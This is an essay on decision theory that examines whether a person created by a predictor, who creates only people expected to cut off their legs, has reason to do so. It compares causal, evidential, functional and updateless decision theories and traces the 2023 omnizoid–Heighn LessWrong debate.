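# Should an agent who already exists take account of the probability that agents like it would exist under other choices?

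## An agent created because it was expected to harm itself

In this decision theory puzzle, a powerful being creates only those people it expects to cut off their own legs one day and gain nothing by it. The prediction determines whether the agent exists, whereas in most puzzles about predicted choices it determines how much money she can get. One of these people knows she was created this way. The dispute is over whether this gives her any reason to cut off her legs.

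The two sides rely on rival theories of rational choice that philosophers developed while debating an older, simpler puzzle about boxes of money.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Utility is a number for how good an agent considers an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Under expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. If we treat money as utility, a ticket with a one in four chance of paying 20, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5, so the agent should choose a sure 6 over the ticket. The theory is normative in the sense used in *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introduction to the field on the discussion forum LessWrong, because it sets a standard for an ideal agent rather than describing how real people choose.

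Both sides accept the rule, but they disagree about which probabilities to use in it when there is a predictor, meaning someone or something that fixes part of the situation in advance based on what the agent is likely to choose. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares give in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in box B if he expected her to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. He has already gone, and nothing she does now can change what is in the boxes.

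Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Taking a box cannot change what the predictor did earlier, so a CDT agent treats the contents of box B as fixed, though unknown. If p is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. But the predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so CDT agents typically find box B empty and leave with $1,000.

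Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that has the highest expected value given that she performs it. If she learns that she has one-boxed, she should be 99% confident that the box was full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. If she learns that she has two-boxed, she should be 99% confident that it was empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. She therefore one-boxes, because doing so is evidence that the box is full, even though she doesn't believe that her act fills it.

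Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both. An FDT agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that would be best if every process computing that procedure gave the same output. A decision procedure here is a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an action. To predict as well as he does, the predictor must have some accurate model of that function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Because the two processes compute the same function, a different output in one would mean a different output in the other. An FDT agent therefore compares "I one-box and the box is 99% likely to be full" with "I two-box and the box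 is 99% likely to be empty". She gets the same $990,000 and $11,000 as the EDT agent, so she one-boxes.

EDT and FDT are different theories, as the smoking lesion problem shows. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. On the standard version of EDT, an agent who would enjoy smoking abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so it would be the same if the agent's decision procedure had a different output. A correlation between choice and circumstance is therefore not enough for an FDT agent, who also needs to know what produces it.

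In another variant, both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. An EDT agent now has nothing left to learn about box B, so she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, while an FDT agent still takes one, as the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) explains in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that two-boxing is rational here. He grants that almost all one-boxers get a million dollars and most two-boxers get $1,000, but he doesn't think this makes the one-boxers rational.

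### The creation case

Put existence in the place of the visible million, and a pair of legs in the place of the extra thousand, and the result is the creation case. Its clearest statement comes from a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* (2023), who boiled it down to three assumptions:

1. A predictor can tell, almost perfectly, whether people will cut off their legs once they exist.
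2. He creates only people who, he predicts, will cut them off.
3. Existing with legs is better than existing without them, which is better than not existing.

The person benefits nobody by cutting off her legs. The predictor decides before she exists and does nothing afterward. If she keeps her legs, he does not punish her, and she continues to exist.

The third assumption gives an order and no amounts. To calculate with it, let existing with legs be worth L = 10, existing without them C = 6, and never existing 0. Let the predictor be right with probability q = 0.99 about either disposition, that is, both about people who would cut and about people who would not. Nothing hangs on these particular figures, which are only there to make the arithmetic possible. Four things can happen:

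| What the person would do if she existed | What the predictor expects | Chance, given what she would do | Outcome | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Cut | 0.99 | She exists without legs | 6 |
| Cut | Keep | 0.01 | She never exists | 0 |
| Keep | Keep | 0.99 | She never exists | 0 |
| Keep | Cut | 0.01 | She exists with legs | 10 |

The dispute depends on the bottom row, where someone exists and keeps her legs. If the predictor were perfect, that row would be empty, because everyone he created would go on to cut. Someone deciding whether to keep her legs would be considering an option the story had already ruled out, and an argument from such a story could prove anything. With q = 0.99, keeping them is possible but rare. If the predictor considers 1,000 possible people who would cut and 1,000 who would keep their legs, he creates on average 990 cutters and 10 keepers. The ten keepers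 exist because he predicted wrongly, and they get the best outcome in the table.

The person who already exists is in a situation like the transparent boxes case, because she can see that the predictor expected her to cut off her legs. CDT and EDT agents both keep their legs, since that gives them 10 rather than 6. An FDT agent cuts hers off, at least if the predictor made his prediction by working through her decision procedure.

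### From Prometheus to the 2023 debate

*You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), a LessWrong post, made existence the prize in such a puzzle long before the version involving legs. Omega, the almost infallible superintelligence from *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an earlier post on the same forum, offers the player two boxes with $100 in each. She may take both or only Box B. Both boxes are full whatever she chooses, so taking both seems clearly better. Omega then reveals that she owes her existence to a god named Prometheus. He had a large set of blueprints for human embryos and created only those he predicted would grow into people who take only Box B in this situation. His foresight was very strong but not perfect.

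The post's author expected three answers from readers. Some would take both boxes because they know they exist whatever they choose. Others would not object to never having existed. A third group would gladly take the single box, using whatever reasoning wins them the million in Newcomb's problem. The author meant the third answer as a trap, and in the second half of the post replaced the god with evolution and challenged readers to refute the result.

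Taking one box costs the player only $100 in this story. A commenter, ArisKatsaris, proposed a harsher version, in which Prometheus creates only people who, he believes, will choose "horrible self-mutilation" over a million dollars. ArisKatsaris asked whether one-boxers would still go along, and said that ArisKatsaris would not. If Prometheus is 99.99% accurate, about 10,000 people will choose mutilation for every one who takes the money, but ArisKatsaris was already sure of being one of the few who would take it. *You're in Newcomb's Box* was updated with a link to this "alternate trap", and its author replied that conclusions of this kind would probably have served better than evolution. The comment already contains most of the creation case. The main difference is that a person who defies Prometheus gains a million dollars as well as staying unharmed, while in the later version she only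 stays unharmed.

The detail about the legs comes from omnizoid, another pseudonymous LessWrong writer, whose two posts in the debate with Heighn don't mention Prometheus. The debate grew out of an article in which omnizoid accused Yudkowsky of being often and confidently wrong, gave his decision theory, FDT, as an example, and called it crazy. omnizoid then asked whether anyone wanted to debate this, and Heighn accepted. They agreed to a short exchange of posts, with Heighn going first.

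In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, dated 4 September 2023 on Heighn's LessWrong page, Heighn answered the examples in omnizoid's article. The creation case was not yet among them. The closest example was a blackmailer who threatens to reveal a victim's worst secrets unless she pays $1, and who almost never picks on people who would refuse. omnizoid thought it obvious that the victim should pay. Heighn thought she should refuse, because she first makes that decision inside the blackmailer's head, when he predicts what she will do, and refusing there means he almost certainly leaves her alone. Heighn's answer to the creation case would have the same structure.

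omnizoid replied some time in the next ten days with *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, and this is where the legs enter the debate. The wording was loose. omnizoid described an agent with a very high probability of creating people who will cut off their legs to no benefit. Strictly speaking there is no predictor in that description, and a creator who just happened to turn out such people would satisfy it. On 14 September Heighn published the third post, complained that the problem was unclear, and supplied the three assumptions. In a comment omnizoid accepted them as the intended reading. Heighn still objected that the original had left out subjunctive dependence, which is fair, though Heighn's own three assumptions leave it out as well. They require an accurate predictor and are silent on how he comes by his accuracy.

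In the fourth post, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, published between 14 and 18 September, omnizoid called the creation case the core of the disagreement and told readers they could skip most of the rest. Heighn wrote the last post, *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5*, on 18 September and finally stated the missing condition: the argument for cutting holds if the predictor implemented the agent's decision procedure when he made his prediction. Heighn took that to be what people usually mean by "predicting" in such puzzles.

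Neither of them had changed position, and the argument has continued. Heighn restated the case for FDT in August 2025, in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*. Bentham's Bulldog, arguing against FDT, offered a variant in 2026 that avoids any puzzle about people who never exist, because everyone in it already exists. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each sleeper with 99.9% accuracy and wakes only those he expects to cut off a leg thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. The 2023 version did not say how the predictor made his predictions, while this one specifies a simulation.

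Bentham's Bulldog also wrote that at most one academic decision theorist accepts FDT, and later lowered the count to zero. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) replies to the first version. Its writer claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist and asks to be counted as a supporter of FDT, but concedes that FDT may have problems with its definitions and tries to build better-defined variants that serve the same purpose.

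### The two positions

According to omnizoid, a person makes decisions only after she exists, and by then her existence is certain whatever she does. Cutting off her legs would harm her greatly and bring her no benefit. She may well benefit from being the type of agent who would cut, since the predictor creates that type, but omnizoid treats this as a separate question from whether cutting is rational.

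Heighn holds that the person's decision procedure ran before she existed, in the predictor's head, while he was considering whether to create her. The procedure must give the same answer there as it does in her, and if that answer is "keep", he almost certainly does not create her. Heighn therefore sees no difference between asking what type of agent to be and asking what to decide, and concludes that the person should cut.

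## Treating one's own existence as settled

The person in the creation case knows that she exists. If she gives this probability 1, she can rule out two of the four possibilities. The remaining two are existing without legs, worth 6, and existing with legs, worth 10, so she should keep her legs. The answer is the same whether the predictor is right 60% or 99.9999% of the time, because his accuracy only affects which people he creates, and she is already certain that he created her.

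### Why CDT and EDT agree

The two older theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, but here they give the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares write the value of an act a, for an agent who has observed x, like this:

- EDT: E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

E stands for expected value, V for how good the outcome is, and the bar for "given that". The "do" in the second formula sets the act to a and leaves unchanged everything the act does not cause. Both formulas take x as given. When x is "I exist", both equal 6 for cutting and 10 for keeping.

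The CDT agent hardly needs the observation to make her choice. Suppose she assigns probability p to the predictor having created her. Her act cannot change p, so cutting is worth 6p and keeping is worth 10p, and keeping is better whenever p is above zero.

An EDT agent's choice depends on whether she knows that she exists. Suppose she could deliberate without knowing this. Learning that she would cut would make her 99% confident that the predictor had created her, and learning that she would keep her legs would make her only 1% confident. Cutting would be worth 0.99 × 6 = 5.94 and keeping 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so she would cut. Once she knows that she exists, neither act changes the probability that he created her. Her act is still evidence about whether the predictor made a mistake, since he expected her to cut and would be wrong if she kept her legs. But his mistake would not make her worse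 off, and keeping her legs is worth 10 rather than 6, so she keeps them.

This requires him to be fallible, because an EDT agent cannot work out what to expect given an event with zero probability.

In the earlier example, 990 of every 1,000 people created choose to cut, which might suggest that a created person ought to expect to cut too. ArisKatsaris, who proposed the self-mutilation version in a comment on *You're in Newcomb's Box*, argued there that the relevant probability is how likely ArisKatsaris is to choose the million dollars, which is close to 1, rather than how likely someone created by Prometheus is to choose mutilation. (The comment puts the second probability near 0, but that must be a slip, because by its own figures it is about 0.9999.) The answer seems right as far as it goes, because what a person knows about herself outweighs statistics about people like her, and a forecast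 that she will cut gives her no reason to do it.

It doesn't affect the case for FDT, though. Heighn's argument depends on a different probability, the chance that the predictor creates someone given what she would do. That chance is 0.99 for cutters and 0.01 for keepers. ArisKatsaris never disputes such figures but treats them as irrelevant to someone who already exists.

### omnizoid's argument

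omnizoid gives the reasons for calling it irrelevant. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A person makes decisions only after the predictor has created her.
2. Once she exists, nothing she does changes whether she exists.
3. Only what an act can change matters to whether the act is rational.
4. So the link between cutting and being created gives her no reason to cut. Cutting costs her her legs and gains her nothing, so she should keep them.

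The first two premises are close to omnizoid's own words. The third is common sense to a causal decision theorist, and omnizoid relies on it when asking why the probability of existing should matter to someone who can no longer affect it. The second premise is less clear than it could be, because omnizoid grants that a person's decisions "influence whether or not you exist", but adds that they come too late to matter. Read charitably, this means that her disposition influenced the predictor, and that this influence is over by the time she decides.

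Heighn attacks the first premise, arguing that the person's decision procedure already ran in the predictor's head. Even if it did, that run is over, and the predictor has created her whatever she does now. The earlier run gives her a reason to cut today only if she should choose the output that is best across both runs, including the one whose effects have already happened. Heighn therefore has to deny the third premise as well. The only way to avoid this is to say that she cannot tell which of the two runs she is, but then she doesn't know that she exists in the sense the argument needs.

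Yudkowsky and Soares openly deny the third premise. In their view, imagining a different act while holding the prediction fixed is like imagining a working calculator showing 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum remains 7,336. They therefore don't accept "she does better by keeping her legs, other things equal" as neutral evidence, since the theories disagree about what counts as "other things equal." In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to the comparison. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we also imagine her decision function outputting one-boxing, which is not impossible.

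The third premise is also stronger than omnizoid needs. An EDT agent rejects it, since she takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem while knowing that she cannot change what is inside, yet she still keeps her legs. The argument needs only the premise that an agent comparing acts should hold fixed whatever she knows for certain. CDT and EDT agents both do this, so someone who recommends cutting has to reject a principle that the two older theories share, which is a bigger step than siding with one-boxers against two-boxers.

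Schwarz endorsed the weaker premise in a 2020 reply to a reader who had pointed him to a defence of FDT. He said that the circumstances leading up to a situation are generally irrelevant to which choice is right. He found this intuitively plausible and had seen no convincing argument against it. That does not prove the premise, but we can test it by replacing existence with other known facts.

### A million dollars in plain view

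The closest test case is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent sees that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares substitute "the box is full" for x in the two formulas above, and both theories then value taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking only box B at $1,000,000. Anyone who keeps her legs because her existence is settled should also take both boxes here, because the $1,000,000 is settled.

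People noticed this as soon as the Prometheus story appeared. One commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* argued that because they existed, the money must already be in the box, so they should take both boxes. Someone replied that the same logic would lead to two-boxing in any transparent Newcomb problem.

However, agents who reason this way rarely find the million in box B. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) puts the expected winnings of a CDT or EDT agent at $11,000, the same as for a two-boxer in the ordinary problem. Such an agent would accept an offer to bind herself beforehand to leaving the thousand whenever box B is full, because that would raise her expected winnings to $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she should leave the thousand even if she never bound herself.

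This is the main reply to the whole position, and how much it hurts depends on who is listening. It does not trouble Schwarz, who grants that two-boxers usually end up poorer. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022) he also explains why he is unmoved by the offer of a binding promise. An agent who has bound herself does take one box, but she doesn't decide to. She carries out an earlier plan, like an automaton. On his view it can be rational to bind oneself and still irrational to choose one box when the choice is open. (Whether agents who end up richer are for that reason more rational is a separate dispute.)

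The reply has more force against the many people who are inclined to leave the thousand. Schwarz reports that many of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supports one-boxing when the boxes are transparent. Such a student can't justify keeping her legs merely by saying that her existence is settled, because she thinks she should leave the thousand even when she can see that the million is already there. She has to find some difference between the two cases.

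### When the known fact is a bad one

In both cases the agent knows something good, that she exists or that she is looking at a million dollars. The critics prefer examples in which the agent knows something bad.

In Schwarz's blackmail case, as in the one omnizoid and Heighn argued over, paying $1 once would save you from ruin, and an FDT agent refuses. Refusers attract fewer threats, but Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who already faces one. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes. Two details of his case rule out the easier defenses of refusing. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even a committed refuser might be blackmailed. You are also certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot deter future blackmailers.

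Schwarz concedes that this is not much of an objection. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. The case vividly illustrates an unwelcome consequence of FDT, but someone who has already accepted that consequence has no new reason to give the theory up.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill (2019) tried to state the principle behind such judgements, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. She doesn't need expected utility theory, because she has no uncertain outcomes to average over. In the creation case, the person knows that she exists and that she is choosing between 6 and 10, so under this principle she should choose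 10.

MacAskill illustrates the principle with a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take Left you will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to find out which box you would take. If he predicted Right, he put a bomb in Left, and if he predicted Left, he put nothing there. He errs only once in a trillion trillion times. He left a note explaining that he predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict your behaviour again.

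CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left. If her procedure outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly did too, in which case there is no bomb and she saves $100. Always taking Left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while always taking Right costs her $100. Left is the better policy unless she would pay more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to avoid the fire, but she is choosing when she can already see the bomb.

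One might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill replies that whatever is part of your evidence gets probability 1, and that even if not, one could write a similar principle for near-certainty.

Defenders of FDT mostly reply that the case singles out the one occasion when a good policy goes wrong. Heighn, in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), points out that someone who takes Left almost never encounters the bomb, and quotes another LessWrong user, Vaniver, who compared the objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's article, compared the person facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds, lost, and now complains that it was a bad bet.

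The passengers and the gambler chose before anything went wrong, but the person in Bomb still has her choice to make, so neither comparison quite fits. A passenger who learned at the gate that her plane would crash should not board it. A closer comparison is a gambler who has lost but hasn't yet paid. A commenter on omnizoid's earlier article described a bet that pays $20 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Someone who treats the result as settled will refuse to pay on tails, so she cannot credibly promise beforehand to pay, and she may never be offered the bet, which is worth $9.50 on average. This example is much more favorable to FDT than Bomb is, because most people think one should pay a lost bet. However, some of that feeling may come from disapproval of cheating rather than from any view about settled facts.

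Bomb also leaves out what the simulated agent saw. As one commenter on MacAskill's article noted, if the simulation saw an empty Left box, then taking Left was the obvious choice for it, and a real person who sees a bomb can infer that the predictor made a mistake. She can then follow the policy "Left if it is empty, Right if there is a bomb", and even a follower of updateless decision theory, who judges policies by the probabilities she had before observing anything, would take Right. The objection works only if the simulation also saw the bomb. The creation case avoids this problem because the predictor asks what a person would do once she exists, which is the situation she is in when she chooses.

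A more important difference between the two cases weakens Heighn's reply. Someone disposed to take Left meets the bomb only if the predictor errs, but someone disposed to cut off her legs faces that choice whenever the predictor is right, which is 99 times in 100. Losing her legs is therefore the normal result of an FDT agent's policy, and she cannot describe it as a rare accident under a sound policy. She can say that she got something in return, since people with her disposition usually exist, whereas the person who burns has only the knowledge that others like her would have saved $100.

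In the creation case, the keeper's situation is the improbable one, and some defenders of FDT emphasize this. In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, one of them argued that "the described situation is real" should not count as a premise of these puzzles. If you would take both transparent boxes, then seeing a full one is "impossible", meaning that it doesn't actually happen, leaving aside very small probabilities. Your answer still matters, because predictors examine what you would do in scenes that never occur. Another commenter found this incoherent, since whatever is happening to an agent is real. The first view has some appeal when the predictor is almost perfect, but it is harder to maintain with q = 0.99, when ten of every thousand people created keep their legs and are as real as the cutters.

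### Is existence different from other known facts?

The principle of holding known facts fixed is not specific to existence, and the argument works just as well when existence is not in question. In the 2026 variant by Bentham's Bulldog, everyone exists from the start, and the predictor decides only whom to wake. A sleeper who wakes can say that the odds of her being awake "are already 100%", just as the created person can say that she already exists. It is hard to see how one of these arguments could succeed and the other fail.

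Existence has some peculiarities that tend to favour keeping the legs. One is that it is unusually hard to doubt. The predictor's note in Bomb could be a lie, and a box that looks full could be a trick, but a person who wonders whether she exists can be certain that she does, at least if she can rule out being the predictor's simulation. So MacAskill's requirement of certainty is easier to meet here than in his own example.

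It also follows that the creation case has no opaque version. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent leaves the thousand when she cannot see into box B and takes it when she can, so she would pay for a blindfold, as Yudkowsky and Soares complain. But no blindfold could keep her from knowing that she exists. The calculation that gave 5.94 for cutting and 0.1 for keeping assumes an agent who does not know whether she exists, and no deliberating person is ever in that position, again setting simulations aside.

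The last peculiarity is that the created person never had a chance to bind herself with a promise before the predictor acted. An agent facing transparent boxes usually existed before the predictor filled them, and could have bound herself then if she had known what was coming. omnizoid makes a similar distinction when a reader brings up Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller who gets a lift only if the driver believes she will pay for it later. omnizoid says that the hitchhiker has an earlier moment when she can try to be rational.

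To make FDT's advice easier to accept, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests that the theory's odd verdicts come from something like "cooperating with your past self", a consideration separate from decision theory proper. This consideration may explain why someone would leave the thousand, but it gives the created person no reason to cut, because she had no past self to cooperate with when the predictor made his choice.

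So the student who leaves the thousand may have a way to keep her legs, provided she left it out of loyalty to a commitment she made, or would have made, before the prediction. An FDT agent cannot use this way out, because she left the thousand on the grounds that the predictor had worked through her decision procedure, and he could do that before she existed.

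## Choosing as if from before one's creation

An FDT agent in the creation case knows that she exists, but when she compares her options, she still counts the possibilities in which the predictor never creates her. Counting them makes cutting look far better than keeping.

### The FDT and UDT formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares write the value of an act a in the same style as their formulas for EDT and CDT:

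- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what she has observed, and G for a graph with arrows from each fact to the facts that depend on it. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision procedure when P, G and x are the inputs. The "do" in this formula sets that output, whereas in the CDT formula it sets the physical act. Whatever depends on the output changes with it, including the forecast of a predictor who worked through the same procedure.

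Unlike the other two formulas, this one has no condition "Obs = x". Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an FDT agent responds to an observation by changing which output she imagines varying, rather than by updating her probabilities. If she sees a full box, she asks what would happen if her procedure returned "take both" on seeing a full box, and she may conclude that the box would probably have been empty.

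One line of their paper seems to contradict this, but it must be a slip. When they apply the formula to the transparent boxes, they include the condition "Obs = full" again. Yet their calculation still counts the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs and the one-boxer faces an empty box. If the agent took the full box as given, those cases would drop out, two boxes would be worth $1,000 more than one, and FDT would give the same answer as its rivals.

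The creation case depends on the same point. If the FDT agent conditions on "I exist", she compares 6 with 10 and keeps her legs. If she doesn't, she compares two policies that differ mainly in how often anyone exists to carry them out. None of the nine dilemmas in the paper concerns whether the agent comes to exist, so Yudkowsky and Soares never say that existence should count as an observation like any other. But their rule makes no exception for existence, and Heighn's argument for cutting works only if there is none.

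Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, applies the idea to whole policies. The agent goes back to the probabilities she had, or would have had, before observing anything, and picks the policy π with the highest value:

- UDT: the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | π) × U(o)

P(o | π) is the prior probability of outcome o if she follows π, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. She finds the best policy, then looks up what it prescribes for her situation. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this policy selection. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also chooses policies, and that choosing policies rather than actions matters only in some dilemmas with several agents. It makes no difference here, because someone the predictor never creates observes nothing and has nothing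 to decide, so a policy for the creation case only has to specify what to do if one exists.

### How accurate the predictor must be

A cutter exists with probability q and a keeper with probability 1 − q, so the two policies are worth what cutting and keeping were worth to the EDT agent who did not know whether she existed:

- Cutting: qC = 0.99 × 6 = 5.94
- Keeping: (1 − q)L = 0.01 × 10 = 0.10

Cutting is the better policy when qC > (1 − q)L, or equivalently when q > L/(L + C). With L = 10 and C = 6, the threshold is 10/16, or 0.625. If the predictor is right only 60% of the time, cutting her legs is worth 3.6 and keeping them is worth 4, so an FDT agent keeps them like everyone else. The threshold rises as life without legs gets worse, reaching about 0.91 if C = 1. If such a life is no better than never existing, no predictor is accurate enough to make cutting the better policy.

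We don't need to assume that the predictor is equally good at spotting cutters and keepers. Let c be the chance that he creates someone who would cut, and k the chance that he creates someone who would keep her legs. Under FDT, cutting is better when cC > kL, that is, when k/c is below C/L = 0.6. An FDT agent still has enough reason to cut if a careless predictor creates only one in ten cutters and one in a hundred keepers, since k/c is then 0.1.

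The same inequality applies if the predictor is perfect but a person he rejects still has a chance r of being born by some route he does not control, in which case she keeps her legs. Nobody who exists can tell by which route she was born. A cutter is certain to exist and gets 6, while a keeper gets 10 with probability r. Cutting is better only if C > rL, so r must be below 0.6. This variant also avoids a problem with an ordinary perfect predictor, under which a living person who keeps her legs is a contradiction. With r = 0.3, there are many such people. An FDT agent still cuts, because 6 is more than 3, while a CDT or EDT agent keeps her legs whatever r is.

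Yudkowsky and Soares accept thresholds of this kind in their own examples. In one of them, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and will otherwise release information that does $1,000,000 of damage. She tries this only on people she expects to pay. If she wrongly targets 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, and an FDT agent refuses even with the letter in her hand. At 0.11% refusing costs $1,100, and she pays. (The paper has 0.011%, evidently a misprint.)

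### Paying for a benefit one already has

So far this is arithmetic, and omnizoid could accept all of it. We still need a reason why someone should leave a fact she is certain of out of her calculation. Defenders of FDT mostly start from cases where people who use everything they know end up badly off.

The most persuasive case is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent would pay, because they would have nothing more to gain by it. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost certainly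 leaves them there.

If we count death in the desert as 0, a free ride as 1,000,000 and a paid ride as 999,000, the formula for the creation case applies unchanged. Paying is worth 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010, and not paying is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. The driver needs to be right only slightly more than half the time for paying to be the better policy. In both cases, someone first provides a large benefit because of what she expects the agent to do, and the agent then chooses when nobody can take the benefit back.

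Many people think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use this judgement to support one-boxing when the boxes are transparent, since they consider the two problems equivalent. But they note that the story has moral overtones, because a hitchhiker who refuses to pay betrays the person who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions that distinguish the two problems deserve little trust. One could equally conclude that the intuition in favour of paying comes from gratitude and honesty, and is weak evidence about rational choice. In the creation case there is no promise to keep, and cutting doesn't benefit the predictor. The created person also gives up a much larger share, 4 of her 10, while the hitchhiker gives up a thousandth of what the ride is worth to her.

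In another puzzle, counterfactual mugging, you have made no promise and get no benefit. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000 if he predicts that you would have paid him $100 on tails. If it lands tails, he asks you for the $100. You hear about the game only after the coin has landed tails. By the probabilities you would have given beforehand, the policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. UDT agents therefore pay, while CDT and EDT agents refuse.

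The person who pays the mugger gets nothing for her $100, because the winner is only someone she might have been. The hitchhiker and the person who cuts off her legs have each already benefited from their dispositions. One can therefore refuse the mugger and still think that the created person should cut off her legs, perhaps because one should give something in return for what one has received. But that is a principle of reciprocity and has little to do with updating. Someone who cuts because she never updates on what she observes must also pay the mugger.

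### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares gives a more general argument in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), replying to an anonymous correspondent. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported the work on FDT.) In his view, a decision procedure is meant to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely. Suppose someone tells an agent that she takes a $100 bill rather than a $1 bill only when a cosmic ray has scrambled her brain, which would mean a $1,000 hospital visit. An EDT agent takes the $1, and the statement remains true of her. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100. Her way of deciding contradicts the statement, so it was never true of her, and nobody can put her in the situation it describes.

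Soares applies this to XOR blackmail. An agent's house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it does, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. If she is someone who pays, the possible outcomes are "letter, no termites" and "no letter, termites", and if she is someone who refuses, they are "letter, termites" and "no letter, no termites". Her decision settles which pair is possible but has no effect on the termites, so paying only wastes $1,000. Soares points out that an agent who reasons like this acts as if she might be in a scene that her own choice will turn out to rule out. In his words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient." He adds that she isn't updating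 on the letter, even while she holds it.

With a perfect predictor, the creation case fits this pattern. The only consistent outcome is that the person never exists if her procedure returns "keep", and that she exists without legs if it returns "cut". Never existing is worse, so she cuts to make that outcome inconsistent.

XOR blackmail supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because a CDT agent also refuses to pay, even though she updates on the letter. She infers that she probably has termites, but sees that paying $1,000 won't remove them. The example counts against EDT, but an agent can choose correctly in it without ignoring anything she knows.

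Soares's correspondent also raised the objection that matters most here, which is that FDT may give the best policy beforehand, but a person who cares about her own life from now on should find out where she stands and then do whatever is best from there. Soares replied that even a CDT agent should commit now to acting like an FDT agent in every problem that starts in the future, because the commitment will influence the predictions. For problems that have already started, he gave the example of a researcher who has a copy of an AI system's source code and can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident of being paid. The system gets a chance to rewrite itself after he has obtained the copy but before he decides. A system that follows CDT still ends up paying, because rewriting itself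 now cannot change the copy he has.

Soares thinks this result is bad enough to count against CDT, but he concedes that no argument would persuade a true CDT agent to act differently in problems that began in her past. The creation case always began in the agent's past, so the created person cannot use the most widely acceptable part of his reply, the advice to commit oneself in advance. The rest of his reply will persuade only people who already find CDT's behaviour in such cases intolerable.

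Some supporters of UDT argue instead from the unity of an agent. An agent's decisions normally serve a common purpose, and good advice should not make them conflict. If you choose to pay when you consider the coin toss in advance but refuse when you see tails, your later decision conflicts with your earlier one. This argument assumes that your earlier and later selves care about the same things. Someone who cares only about the actual world can refuse the mugger without inner conflict, because after the toss she knows which world is actual. Likewise, a created person who cares how her own life goes, and not how often people with her disposition come to exist, can keep her legs without inner conflict.

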